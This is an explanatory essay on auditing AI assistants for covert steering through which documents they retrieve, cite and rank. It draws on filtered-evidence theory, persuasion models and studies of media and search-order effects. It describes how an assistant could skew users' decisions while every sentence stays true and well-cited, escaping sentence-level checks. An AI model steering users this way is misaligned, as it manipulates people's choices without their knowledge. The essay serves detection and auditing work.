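# Detecting covert influence through an AI assistant's choice of what to retrieve

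## How an assistant's search can influence a decision

An AI assistant with a search tool answers questions from documents it looks up, as well as from what its language model learned in training. Someone who asks which mattress to buy or which pension plan to join gets a few paragraphs and a handful of links, and the assistant leaves out most of the relevant pages. Retrieval means finding documents and choosing which to read, cite or show. An assistant can use it to influence a person's decision without stating anything false, because the person sees only the pages the assistant selects, in the order and at the time it chooses.

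Detecting such influence is largely a measurement problem. Researchers have audited search engines and recommender systems for over a decade, and much of what they learned applies to assistants. Assistants are harder to audit, though, because they leave the user fewer choices than a page of search results does and show less of what they rejected.

Most assistants search only when somebody asks them something. In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI released personal agents that also search and act unprompted. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's Muse in its first six weeks, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. A quarter of them use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. Weekly use is lower. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at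 least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The other million or so perhaps only read what Muse sent them. OpenAI extended its equivalent, Dots, to its $20-a-month plan and to Europe on December 2, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects. It has its own browser and keeps working after the user closes the chat, as Keverenge (2026) explained in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

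### One request, step by step

When a person asks "Should I get A or B?", the assistant has to decide whether to search and what words to use. In Amazon's *Web Search*, a tool for developers, the model makes both decisions. It judges whether the request needs current information, writes one or more queries, and can reword them and search again if the results fall short. Microsoft also offers a simpler mode that passes the user's own words straight to the search tool, which gives the model much less control. How often an assistant searches depends heavily on the question. In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 80 real requests to ChatGPT and observed a search for 18 of the 23 commercial ones but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. The sample is small and Tannenbaum works for a firm that measures how visible brands are in AI answers, but one would expect an assistant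 to search when someone is deciding what to buy. The wording of a query matters because "A long-term reliability" and "A common faults" return different pages. Some interfaces show the user the queries the assistant sent, but not the ones it could have sent instead.

The search engine then returns a list, usually with a title, an address and a short extract for each page. Most users of an assistant never see this list. The model has little control over it, but the product's developer chose the engine, and engines differ a lot. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), a comparison of search systems, found that the 100 web domains OpenAI's search model drew on most overlapped by only 25% with the top 100 in ordinary Google results.

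After searching, an assistant chooses which results to open. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two research agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, 18 times each. The agent with an OpenAI model opened official documents, mostly the companies' own filings, and searched inside them. The agent with an Anthropic model opened no page in any run and wrote its reports from the search results alone. A reader could not have guessed this from the citations, because the agent that opened no pages cited 35 sources per report on average, while the other cited 7.

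*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant's search as a loop in which everything found so far influences the next query, the next document and the decision to stop. An early page in favour of A can lead the assistant to make more queries of the same kind, find more pages in favour of A, and stop before it finds anything in favour of B. The answer doesn't show the user which searches the assistant left out.

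The assistant then decides which of the pages it read to cite. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared pages visited with pages cited in about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages and cited a median of five. OpenAI's models showed almost no gap, which the researchers attributed to logs that seemed to list only cited pages. Those models are old now, and assistants now cite sources more regularly. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, found in-text citations in 91.2% of answers.

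This is the first step where the user sees anything, though not everything that went into the answer. OpenAI's *Web search* tool gives developers the text with inline citations and a list of the cited addresses to display. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) studied Google's AI Overviews on 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 overviews cited no sources, while the rest cited only 8.5 on average. Few people follow the links. *User First Intelligence* (2026) repeats Chapekis and Lieb's finding that visitors clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that showed a summary. Most readers therefore rely on the assistant's account of a document without reading the document itself.

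An assistant can also influence a decision through the order of its answer and the timing of its suggestions. Something has to come first in the answer, and order changes what people read and choose. An assistant has far more control over timing when it speaks up unprompted than when it waits for questions. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) defines proactivity as inferring what users need and offering suggestions without an explicit prompt, and treats timing as central to it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". If an agent suggests replacing an old mattress on the morning a sale begins, it determines what the person is deciding about as well as what they read. The person can't see the suggestions that the agent held back.

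### Twenty documents, five places

Suppose that twenty documents bear on the choice between A and B, ten in favour of each, and the assistant shows five of them. The twenty documents are the candidate pool, meaning the documents that the assistant could have used for this question. An auditor fixes this pool before the audit starts. Xiao and colleagues give each document in such a pool an evidence score from -1 to 1, where the sign shows which side the document supports and the size shows how strongly. For simplicity, suppose each document for A scores 1 and each document for B scores -1, so the pool averages zero.

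There are 15,504 ways to pick five documents from twenty. If the assistant drew them blindly, with no regard to side, the results would fall out like this:

| Shown for A | Shown for B | Average evidence score | Share of blind draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 34.8% |
| 2 | 3 | -0.2 | 34.8% |
| 1 | 4 | -0.6 | 13.5% |
| 0 | 5 | -1.0 | 1.6% |

An answer with five items can't exactly match an evenly split pool, because five is odd. Lopsided answers are not rare, since three in ten random draws give one side at least four of the five items.

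### Why true and well-cited answers pass inspection

Now suppose all five documents favour A. One reports a laboratory test that A won, another describes A's longer guarantee, and the others are similar. The assistant summarises them accurately and links to each. A fact-checker finds that every sentence is true, and a citation-checker finds that every linked document supports the sentence that cites it. Both have done their jobs correctly, but neither has any reason to look at the ten documents that favour B, because no sentence in the answer refers to them.

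Checks that judge a report one sentence at a time can miss evidence that the search left out. Under the annotation guidelines of *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a project that traces mistakes in AI research reports, annotators judge whether each sentence is faithful to the material the system gathered. This is a sensible way to catch invented claims, but a page the system never gathered cannot count against any sentence. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about citation support, factual correctness and ratings of usefulness, since a report can do well on all three even when its evidence is one-sided. They add that reading the report will not reveal whether the one-sidedness came from the search results, the choice of what to open or stopping early.

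An audit has to cover the documents an assistant retrieves as well as the sentences it writes. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reaches a similar position about search engines, and recommends keeping separate records of which sources an AI overview shows and what the overview states.

### Skew, steering and the innocent explanations

Skew is a measured departure, in one direction, from what an assistant with no hidden aim would have shown, whatever the cause. Steering is skew that comes from an aim nobody has told the user about, whether the aim belongs to the model, its provider or a third party. Much skew has more ordinary causes.

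Relevance is the most common reason a search favours one option. If a person asks for the quieter of two mattresses and only the documents about one of them mention noise, a good search tool ranks those documents first. Problems arise when the request doesn't define the standard for comparison. Sharma and Suchdev asked for special attention to long-term growth without defining it. Four reports from the OpenAI-based agent weighed growth against risk or predictability and ranked Microsoft higher. Two from the Anthropic-based agent considered the pace of growth and ranked Alphabet higher. The researchers had given neither agent any reason to favour a company. The undefined term was enough to produce opposite rankings, and an auditor who saw only the rankings might well have suspected covert influence.

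Personalisation that the user asked for can have very large effects. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections, keeping the search results fixed and varying only a stored note about the user, of the kind that assistants keep as "memory". A note that the user preferred a certain publisher raised that publisher's presence among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points, which is what someone who told the assistant to remember this preference would want. Other notes are harder to classify. One that merely identified the user as a Republican shifted citations to the right, and one that expressed distrust of mainstream media raised the citation of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. A user who mentions a party has not obviously asked for different sources, but the shift could occur without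 anyone intending it, so it looks more like accidental bias than steering.

A search engine can also introduce accidental bias. *Answer Bubbles* found that Reddit appeared in ordinary Google results for 42% of queries, while OpenAI's search model leaned towards encyclopedias and news agencies. If A's admirers post on forums and journalists write about B's, Google's results will skew towards A and OpenAI's towards B, even though nobody planned it.

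Providers and third parties can both have reasons to steer a user's decision. Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. A provider that earns more from A than from B has a reason to show A, though this doesn't mean that Muse ranks anything by fee. Among third parties, an industry now rewrites web pages so that AI systems will pick them up. Steering is hard to detect because a query for "A long-term reliability" looks the same in a log whether the assistant sent it to help the user or the seller. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) observe that purpose "is not visible in an action's surface form" and propose that systems record the pending decision, the evidence before and after each search, and what the agent expected the search to change. Even that record would depend on the agent reporting its expectations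 honestly.

### Why every audit needs a baseline

If an assistant shows five documents for A, an auditor can tell whether that is skewed only by comparing it with a baseline, which is what an assistant with no hidden aim would have shown. Nobody can observe that assistant, so the auditor has to build a stand-in for it, and the choice of stand-in changes the result.

The simplest baseline is the average of the pool. In the example it is zero, so five documents for A give a skew of 1, the largest possible. But suppose the ten documents for B are copies of a single press release. If the auditor counts them as one document, the pool has ten documents for A and one for B, and its average is 0.82. The same five documents then have a skew of only 0.18. Xiao and colleagues weight all documents equally, but they call this a convention and allow other weights if the auditor fixes them beforehand. They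 also warn that the average is a baseline only for that pool and doesn't show which side is right. If A really is better, a pool with ten documents for each side makes B look better than it is.

Hagar used a different stand-in, the same agent in a standard configuration with one component changed at a time. This cleanly isolates the effect of a stored note, but it cannot reveal a bias already in the standard configuration, because that bias affects both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

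No ranking is neutral, so none can serve as the baseline everywhere. Putting the newest documents first favours the option with more recent publicity, putting the most-linked first favours the better-known brand, and alphabetical order favours names that come early in the alphabet. Shuffling the documents comes closest to neutral because it treats both sides equally over many answers, but each user still gets one particular order, and a shuffle ignores relevance, which is what people use a search tool for. Choosing a baseline means deciding what the user was owed, and an auditor does better to state that decision openly than to present it as an objective fact.

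### False alarms, power and noise

Even with an agreed baseline, chance makes skew hard to detect from a single answer. Suppose an auditor reports skew towards A whenever at least four of an answer's five documents favour A. The table of blind draws implies that this auditor would wrongly report skew in a perfectly even-handed assistant about 15% of the time. This is the test's false-alarm rate, the chance of reporting skew when there is none. Requiring all five documents to favour A lowers the rate below 2%, but the test would then never detect an assistant that always shows four documents for A and one for B. The stricter test has no statistical power against this assistant, where power is the chance of detecting skew of a given size when it exists. The auditor can avoid this trade-off by collecting many answers instead of one, but detecting small skews takes a great many.

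A further problem is that an assistant's answers can differ greatly even when an auditor sends identical queries under identical conditions. The size of this variation is called the noise floor. Sharma and Suchdev collected all their runs within about six minutes, so the web had little time to change. Even so, two reports from the Anthropic-based agent shared only 5% of their cited sources on average, and the sources varied widely even between runs of the same prompt. The average overlap for the OpenAI-based agent was 44%. With agents like these, an auditor who sends one question from two accounts and gets different documents has learned almost nothing about whether the account affects what is retrieved.

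Their statistics also show how careful auditors handle false positives and missed differences. With 46 tests, some will look positive by luck, so they adjusted the results to hold the chance of even one false positive to 5% at most, which also made real differences harder to detect. They point out that with six runs per prompt and agent, the study may have missed smaller differences, and that a nonsignificant result means only that they detected no difference. A company whose assistant has passed an audit of that size can truthfully report that the auditors found no skew, even if the assistant has a skew too small for the audit to detect.

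## Selection: how true evidence can mislead

Five true documents in favour of A are real evidence for A. How far they should change a reader's mind depends on how the assistant picked them, and the reader can't tell this from the documents alone. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the problem using a coin.

### Three heads out of ten flips

A coin is biased to land either heads two times in three or tails two times in three, and at the start both biases are equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. How likely is it now that the coin favours heads?

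A heads-biased coin is twice as likely to produce a head as a tails-biased one, so each head doubles the odds that the coin is heads-biased and each tail halves them. A listener who takes the report at face value doubles the odds three times, from 1:1 to 8:1, which is a probability of 89%. But a listener who knows that the reporter mentions every head and no tails can infer that the other seven flips were tails. This listener also halves the odds seven times, from 8:1 to 1:16, which is a probability of 6%. Davis works out both figures in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* and points out that the reported flips are the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from what the listener believes about the reporter's rule.

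The answer depends on how the reporter chooses which flips to mention. Suppose the reporter wants people to believe the coin is biased toward heads, has room to mention three flips, and reports three heads whenever there are at least three. A heads-biased coin gives at least three heads in ten flips 99.7% of the time, but a tails-biased coin does so 70.1% of the time. The report therefore multiplies the odds that the coin is heads-biased by only 99.7/70.1, or about 1.42.

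| How the reporter chooses | What the listener can infer | Odds for heads-biased | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on flips 4, 6 and 9 beforehand | Three heads | 8:1 | 89% |
| Names any three heads, if there are three | At least three heads in ten | 1.42:1 | 59% |
| Names the first three heads, then stops | Three heads and six tails | 1:8 | 11% |
| Names every head | Three heads and seven tails | 1:16 | 6% |

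The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, the host opens door 2 to show an empty room, and the contestant may switch to door 3. If the host always reveals an empty room, the contestant should switch. If the host opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the one with the money, switching loses it.

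An assistant that can show only a few documents is most like the reporter who names any three heads. Suppose that each of the twenty documents about A and B, ten on each side, independently had a two-in-three chance of favouring the better product. A reader who started at even odds and read all twenty would still put the probability that A is better at 50%, because the two sides cancel. A reader who saw five documents for A and took them as a fair sample would double the odds five times, to 32:1, or 97%. A reader who knew that the assistant shows five documents for A whenever it can find them would reach only 54%, because a pool of twenty contains at least five documents for A 85% of the time even when B is better. Real documents often copy one another, so even a fair sample of five should leave a reader less than 97% sure.

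A large pool of evidence makes selective reporting easier. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In 10,000 flips it will produce about 100 tails, which is plenty for a reporter to convince a trusting listener that the coin favours tails. An assistant that searches the web has a very large pool to select from, and it includes bad reviews of nearly every product.

In a comment under the original post, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief should rise with each good point a one-sided arguer makes, then drop sharply when the arguer finishes, because the listener now knows that no more points are coming. This reasoning works if the arguer would have kept going had there been more to say. When an assistant stops at five items because the layout has room for five, the user can't tell from this whether there were more.

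Readers should still consider filtered evidence, and Yudkowsky warns against using the filter as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome fact. Someone who already knows the case for B learns nothing new from an assistant's silence about it, and still has to account for the facts in favour of A. The risk is to readers who are hearing about the subject for the first time and from one side only, as many people who ask an assistant about pension plans are.

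A filter can also skew a discussion while letting some of the other side's facts through. Davis imagines nine facts about a political question, of which three help the Greens, three help the Blues and three help neither. Green partisans repeat only the six that don't help the Blues. More scrupulous people in a Green city mention all nine, but they fear being taken for Blues and bring up each Blue fact a third as often as each of the others. Davis scores a discussion by its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads attention over the facts. An even discussion scores 3.17, the partisans 2.58 and the scrupulous 3.03. If a Green fact counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a Blue one as -1, the even discussion averages 0, the partisans 0.5 and the scrupulous 0.29. The scrupulous discussion scores close to the even one on entropy but keeps more than half of the partisans' skew, which an auditor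 would miss by checking only that both sides appeared.

### When silence counts against the sender

Economists have a classic reason to doubt that withholding evidence works, which they call unravelling. In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom argued that a sender who can prove the truth will end up revealing all of it, because sceptical readers treat silence as bad news. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) retells the argument.

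Suppose a seller knows a mattress's laboratory score, a whole number from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely. The seller can publish the score or keep quiet, but can't fake it, and buyers pay more when they expect a higher score. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 5.5. Sellers with a 6 or more would then gain by publishing, so buyers would assume that a quiet seller had a score from 1 to 5, with an average of 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 would then gain by publishing too, which would leave only scores from 1 to 3 unpublished. Sellers with a 3 would publish next, then those with a 2. In the end, only sellers with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and buyers would assume that any quiet seller had a 1.

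This argument depends on conditions that rarely hold for an assistant's users. If they did hold, covert selection would fail, because a user who saw five documents for A and none for B would assume that whatever was missing was as unfavorable to A as possible.

Full disclosure also depends on the buyer being able to respond by degrees, for example by paying a little more or buying a little less. Titova and Zhang show that it can fail when the buyer has only a few options, and most easily when the choice is simply to buy or not. Suppose a buyer wants a mattress only if its expected score is at least 7. Every seller with a score from 4 to 10 can truthfully state that the score is "at least 4". Those seven scores average 7, so the buyer buys. A seller with a 10 would sell no more mattresses by publishing the exact score. The buyer reasons perfectly and knows what the sellers are doing, but three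 times in seven still gets a mattress scoring 4, 5 or 6, which an informed buyer would have refused. A user who asks an assistant "Should I get A or B?" is also choosing between two options.

Unravelling also requires the buyer to know that the seller has a score to hide. Dye (1985) began a line of research on senders whose stock of evidence the receiver doesn't know. Suppose that half of all mattresses have never been tested. A seller may now be silent because there is no score to publish, so sellers with scores of 1 to 4 can hide among those with none. Buyers who allow for this correctly will value a silent seller's mattress at 4.6, which is far too high for a mattress that scored 1 and a little too low for the average untested one. A seller with a 5 still publishes, because 5 is better than 4.6, so unravelling stops partway.

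A user has less information than these buyers, who at least know how many sellers have a score. When an assistant shows no evidence in favour of B, the user doesn't know whether it had any.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) examines how it matters whether readers know how many tests a sender can run. In its model, the sender runs one public test, then can run more in private and publish only the results that help. The paper's real-world case is drug companies. Merck, for instance, delayed releasing data from later trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. If readers know that the sender can run at most four extra tests, the sender can prove that nothing is missing by publishing four extra results. No number of published results can prove this to readers who don't know the limit. By the same logic, a provider could reassure users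 by fixing how many pages its assistant opens for each question and listing them all. A list of citations with no fixed total doesn't give users that assurance.

### Readers who do not notice the filter

All these arguments assume a reader who thinks about what is missing. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) consider an algorithm that sees every fact about a case and shows a person a few of them. They distinguish a sophisticated reader, who draws inferences from both the facts shown and the algorithm's choice of those facts, from a naive reader, who treats the choice as uninformative. If X is the full set of facts, I the chosen subset and σ the rule that chooses it, the naive reader's belief is P(X | X_I) and the sophisticated reader's is P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I). In the coin example, the listener who went to 8:1 was naive and the listener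 who went to 1:16 was sophisticated.

In one of their examples, a case consists of two numbers. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or some odd number, say 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm can show only one of the numbers, and it shows the first when their sum is odd and the second when it is even. A sophisticated reader always recovers both. If the algorithm shows that the first number is 1, the sum must be odd, so the second number is 0. A naive reader seeing the same 1 guesses 4.5 for the second number, halfway between 0 and 9. Over the four cases, the naive reader's average squared error is 10.25. It would have been 0.25 if the algorithm had always shown the second number.

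Guo and Spiess assume throughout that the algorithm's designer and the reader want the same thing, so their example shows that a well-meant rule can leave a naive reader badly wrong without any steering. They also give a good argument for selection. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, an algorithm that chose up to ten characteristics to suit each home cut the reader's loss by more than half compared with a fixed list. It also did better than showing all 43 characteristics other than the price, because extra facts sometimes mislead a naive reader more than they help. An auditor therefore can't assume that everything an assistant leaves out is harmful to the user.

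Guo and Spiess expect real people to be a mixture of the two types, and laboratory experiments suggest that many are close to naive. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke found that a substantial fraction of participants used the average of the information in front of them as their estimate for the whole population, even though a selection process had determined what they saw. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence that people also neglected selection in an investment game where they learned from others' results.

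Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Senders in their game disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback on what the senders had hidden. Someone who buys a mattress on an assistant's advice seldom gets such feedback on the pages that recommended a different one.

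The obvious remedy is to tell people about the filter. Davis calls blatant cherry-picking "the best kind", because a listener who knows the selection rule can correct for it. This is one reason it matters whether a provider discloses an aim, since readers can discount an advertisement they recognise as one. Courts instead hear two opposed advocates, so that someone has a motive to bring up each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, and less well when there are many.

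### Persuading a judge who knows the rule

A reader who knows the selection rule won't draw false conclusions, but the sender can still benefit. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in a model they called Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender designs the evidence and the receiver knows the design and reasons perfectly. In their example, the sender is a prosecutor who wants convictions and the receiver is a judge who wants correct verdicts.

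In the standard example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is only 30% likely to be guilty. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

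The prosecutor has told no lies and the judge has made no mistake in reasoning, yet only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. By convicting those 60 people, the judge reaches 70 correct verdicts in 100 (30 guilty people convicted and 40 innocent people acquitted), the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

The result requires the prosecutor to choose a method of investigation before learning anything about the defendant, and then to disclose whatever it turns up. Dai and colleagues note that without this commitment, a prosecutor who mainly wants convictions can't credibly tell the judge anything useful.

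An assistant meets half of this condition. Its provider builds the selection rule before the user asks anything, and the rule applies to millions of questions, which looks a lot like commitment. But the judge in the model also knows the method, and an assistant's user doesn't. A hidden rule can sway a user who trusts the assistant more than the prosecutor could sway the judge, but it may have less effect on a user who suspects the rule exists, because that user discounts honest answers along with slanted ones.

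Dai and colleagues identify when that suspicion hurts the sender. In their example the receiver chooses 0, 2 or 3, which could be the number of mattresses a small hotel orders. The hotel orders none if it thinks the chance that the mattress is good is below one third, three if the chance is above two thirds, and two in between. If the chance is one half, the seller is tempted to run another, decisive test in private and publish the result only if it is favourable. A good result raises the order from two to three, and hiding a bad one leaves the order at two. A hotel that suspects this will discount what the seller publishes, and the seller may end up with less than if it had committed to openness.

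The prosecutor doesn't face this temptation, because the judge already convicts at 50% and more evidence could not improve on that. A choice between two options therefore suits the sender here, as it did the sellers with mediocre mattresses.

### True stories about vaccines

These models show that selection can work on both careful and careless readers, but not how much true content influences real people. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated that influence for Covid vaccines in the United States in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*.

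The researchers began with survey experiments on 18,725 people. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, 8,603 people took part in a test of 40 false items and 10,122 in a test of 90 widely shared articles. Seeing one false item lowered people's stated intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. The best predictor of harm was how strongly a story implied that vaccines endanger health. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate the effect of 13,206 links, and weighted each estimate by how often people had viewed the link.

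According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from a University of Minnesota research centre, links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The flagged links were more persuasive per view, but they received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views. On these figures, removing every flagged link would have prevented about 2% of the combined effect. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* gives a back-of-the-envelope figure of 3 million people for the effect of the unflagged links.

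The most prominent example was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died after a vaccination. According to the science news service EurekAlert!, nearly 55 million people saw it. The death was real, but the headline gave no indication of how rare such cases are or whether the vaccine was the cause.

The randomised part is convincing evidence that individual headlines can change what people say they will do. The total of 2.28 points needs more assumptions, because it relies on estimates for thousands of links that no participant saw and assumes that reading a headline in a survey affects people much as scrolling past it does. It also measures intentions rather than vaccinations. Some unflagged content may be false, since fact-checkers can't look at everything.

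The main limitation for an audit of assistants is that nobody chose these stories for the people who read them. A newspaper worded the headline, friends shared it and Facebook's ranking spread it, so the study can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of framing. It does show that a check for false statements would have caught little.

### Fox viewers who switched to CNN

Political scientists Broockman and Kalla found 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American network, who were willing to watch its rival CNN for pay. The viewers were mostly strong conservatives and watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the researchers paid 304 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN for a month and used the other 459 as the control group.

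Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours a week from August 31 to September 25, 2020. That is a little over 20 hours of television. The researchers told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that participants had to pass quizzes on the programmes to be paid, and that they answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

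The researchers attribute what followed to "partisan coverage filtering", in which each network reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out the others. That month, CNN focused on Covid and election integrity, and Fox on race and protests. CNN filtered its coverage too. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), Kalla said Fox had covered the Abraham Accords, a diplomatic success for President Trump, about fifteen times as much as CNN did.

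Three days after the payments stopped, the two groups' beliefs differed noticeably. According to CJR, the paid group was 13 points less likely to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won, and 11 points less likely to think that the president should focus on violent protesters before the coronavirus. *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes?* (News Literacy Matters, 2022) reports that members of the paid group were also 5 points more likely to believe that people can suffer from long Covid. Their rating of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale for warmth towards a person. Their views on policing, climate change and race hardly moved, and the researchers saw no effect on how they voted. However, a simple comparison of groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at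 least about 0.2 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a small effect on voting.

After years of watching Fox, the paid viewers became more aware of its filter only when they spent a few weeks seeing what it left out. They became more likely, by 0.20 standard deviations, to disagree that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. They also learned from CNN without coming to like it any better, so distrusting a source protects people less than one might hope. Lempinen reports that two months later, most of the viewers had gone back to Fox and to their earlier opinions.

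Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the change of channel must have caused the differences. Selection is a plausible reason, since beliefs shifted most on matters that the two networks covered differently, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. CNN and Fox also differ in their presenters, tone and sometimes accuracy. Truth or Fiction notes that the researchers did not tell the paid group to stop watching Fox. Some of the effect may therefore come from watching CNN and some from watching less Fox. The participants also knew they were watching a rival network, while an assistant's user may see no sign of a slant.

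To measure the effect of selection alone, a researcher would have to start from one pool of true documents, leave their wording unchanged, and vary only which documents each person sees. Experiments on the order of search results come close, because they keep the pages the same and change only their order.

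## Ranking: how order changes what people read and choose

A search engine or an assistant can influence a decision just by changing the order of the documents it shows, even if it leaves none out, because people start at the top of a list and often stop well before the end. Researchers call this tendency position bias. An auditor who records which documents a system showed, but not their order, will miss this kind of influence.

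### Looking and clicking

A common model of position bias assumes that the chance of someone looking at a document depends only on its rank, and that the chance of them clicking it once they have looked depends only on the document. The overall chance of a click is the product of the two.

Suppose a list has two documents for mattress A and two for mattress B, each with an appeal of 50%. All users look at the first rank, but only 20% reach the fourth. The table uses these invented numbers to show what happens when the second and fourth documents swap places.

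| Rank | Chance of looking | Original order | Clicks per 100 users | After the swap | Clicks per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | For A | 50 | For A | 50 |
| 2 | 60% | For A | 30 | For B | 30 |
| 3 | 40% | For B | 20 | For B | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | For B | 10 | For A | 10 |

The swap triples the exposure of one document for B and cuts the exposure of one document for A to a third of what it was. Clicks on documents for A drop from 80 to 60, and clicks on documents for B rise from 30 to 50. The unweighted average of the evidence scores is zero in both orders. If an auditor weights each score by the chance that a reader looks at that document, the average is 0.45 before the swap and 0.09 after it.

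Quality only partly makes up for a bad position. Even if the document in fourth place were so good that everyone who saw it clicked, it would get 20 clicks, fewer than the ordinary document in second place.

A 2015 paper by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, which Epstein reprinted in his 2023 testimony to the US Senate, *America's Digital Shield*, cites an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine. The first result drew 32.5% of clicks and the second 17.6%. This difference is weak evidence for an effect of position, because a search engine tries to put the best result first, and that result may deserve more clicks. The drop between pages is better evidence. The last result on the first page drew 140% more clicks than the first result on the second page. Adjacent results are probably about equally good, so most of that gap must come from how many people looked at each one.

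Users probably show less position bias with a short answer from an assistant than with a long list of links, since they can read a five-item answer in a minute. But the assistant's model receives a ranked list before it writes the answer, and order affects language models too.

### Five experiments on undecided voters

Epstein and Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 people to test whether the order of search results alone could change votes. They named the result the search engine manipulation effect.

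The first four experiments used Australia's 2010 election, because few Americans knew the candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Participants read a short biography of each candidate, rated them and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine. Every group could open the same 30 real search results, listed six to a page, but the order differed. One group saw the results most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last, a second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Afterwards, participants said again whom they would vote for.

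The first three experiments took place in San Diego with 102 people each. In the first, every result on the opening page favoured the same candidate, and a quarter of the people who saw a biased list showed signs of noticing. The researchers then tried to hide the bias by putting a result favouring the opponent in fourth place in the second experiment, and in third place, where more people would see it, in the third. Five of the six results on the opening page still favoured one candidate, but nobody in the third experiment showed any awareness of bias.

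The fourth experiment repeated this last design online with 2,100 people from all 50 states. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 national election, with 2,150 voters who had not yet voted and knew the three main candidates well. Only 0.5% of these voters showed awareness.

In the table below, "supporters" are the people in the biased groups who preferred the candidate that their own list favoured.

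| Experiment | Supporters before | Supporters after | People in biased groups | Relative rise | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 31 | 46 | 68 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, opponent in 4th place | 30 | 49 | 68 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, opponent in 3rd place | 30 | 41 | 68 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| US online, opponent in 3rd place | 701 | 961 | 1,400 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
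| India, during the election | 728 | 805 | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

The small San Diego experiments are too noisy to compare with one another. The stronger mask seems to have weakened the effect, but with 68 people in each experiment, the difference could be due to chance. The US online experiment is much more reliable.

### What the 37.1% measures

The best-known figures from these experiments are relative. The paper defines "vote manipulation power" as (x′ − x)/x, where x is the number of people who supported the favored candidate before the search and x′ the number after it. In the US online experiment, the favored candidates gained 260 supporters, which is 37.1% of the 701 they started with but 18.6% of the 1,400 people who saw a biased list. When two options start level, the relative rise is double the change in percentage points, and when three start level it is triple.

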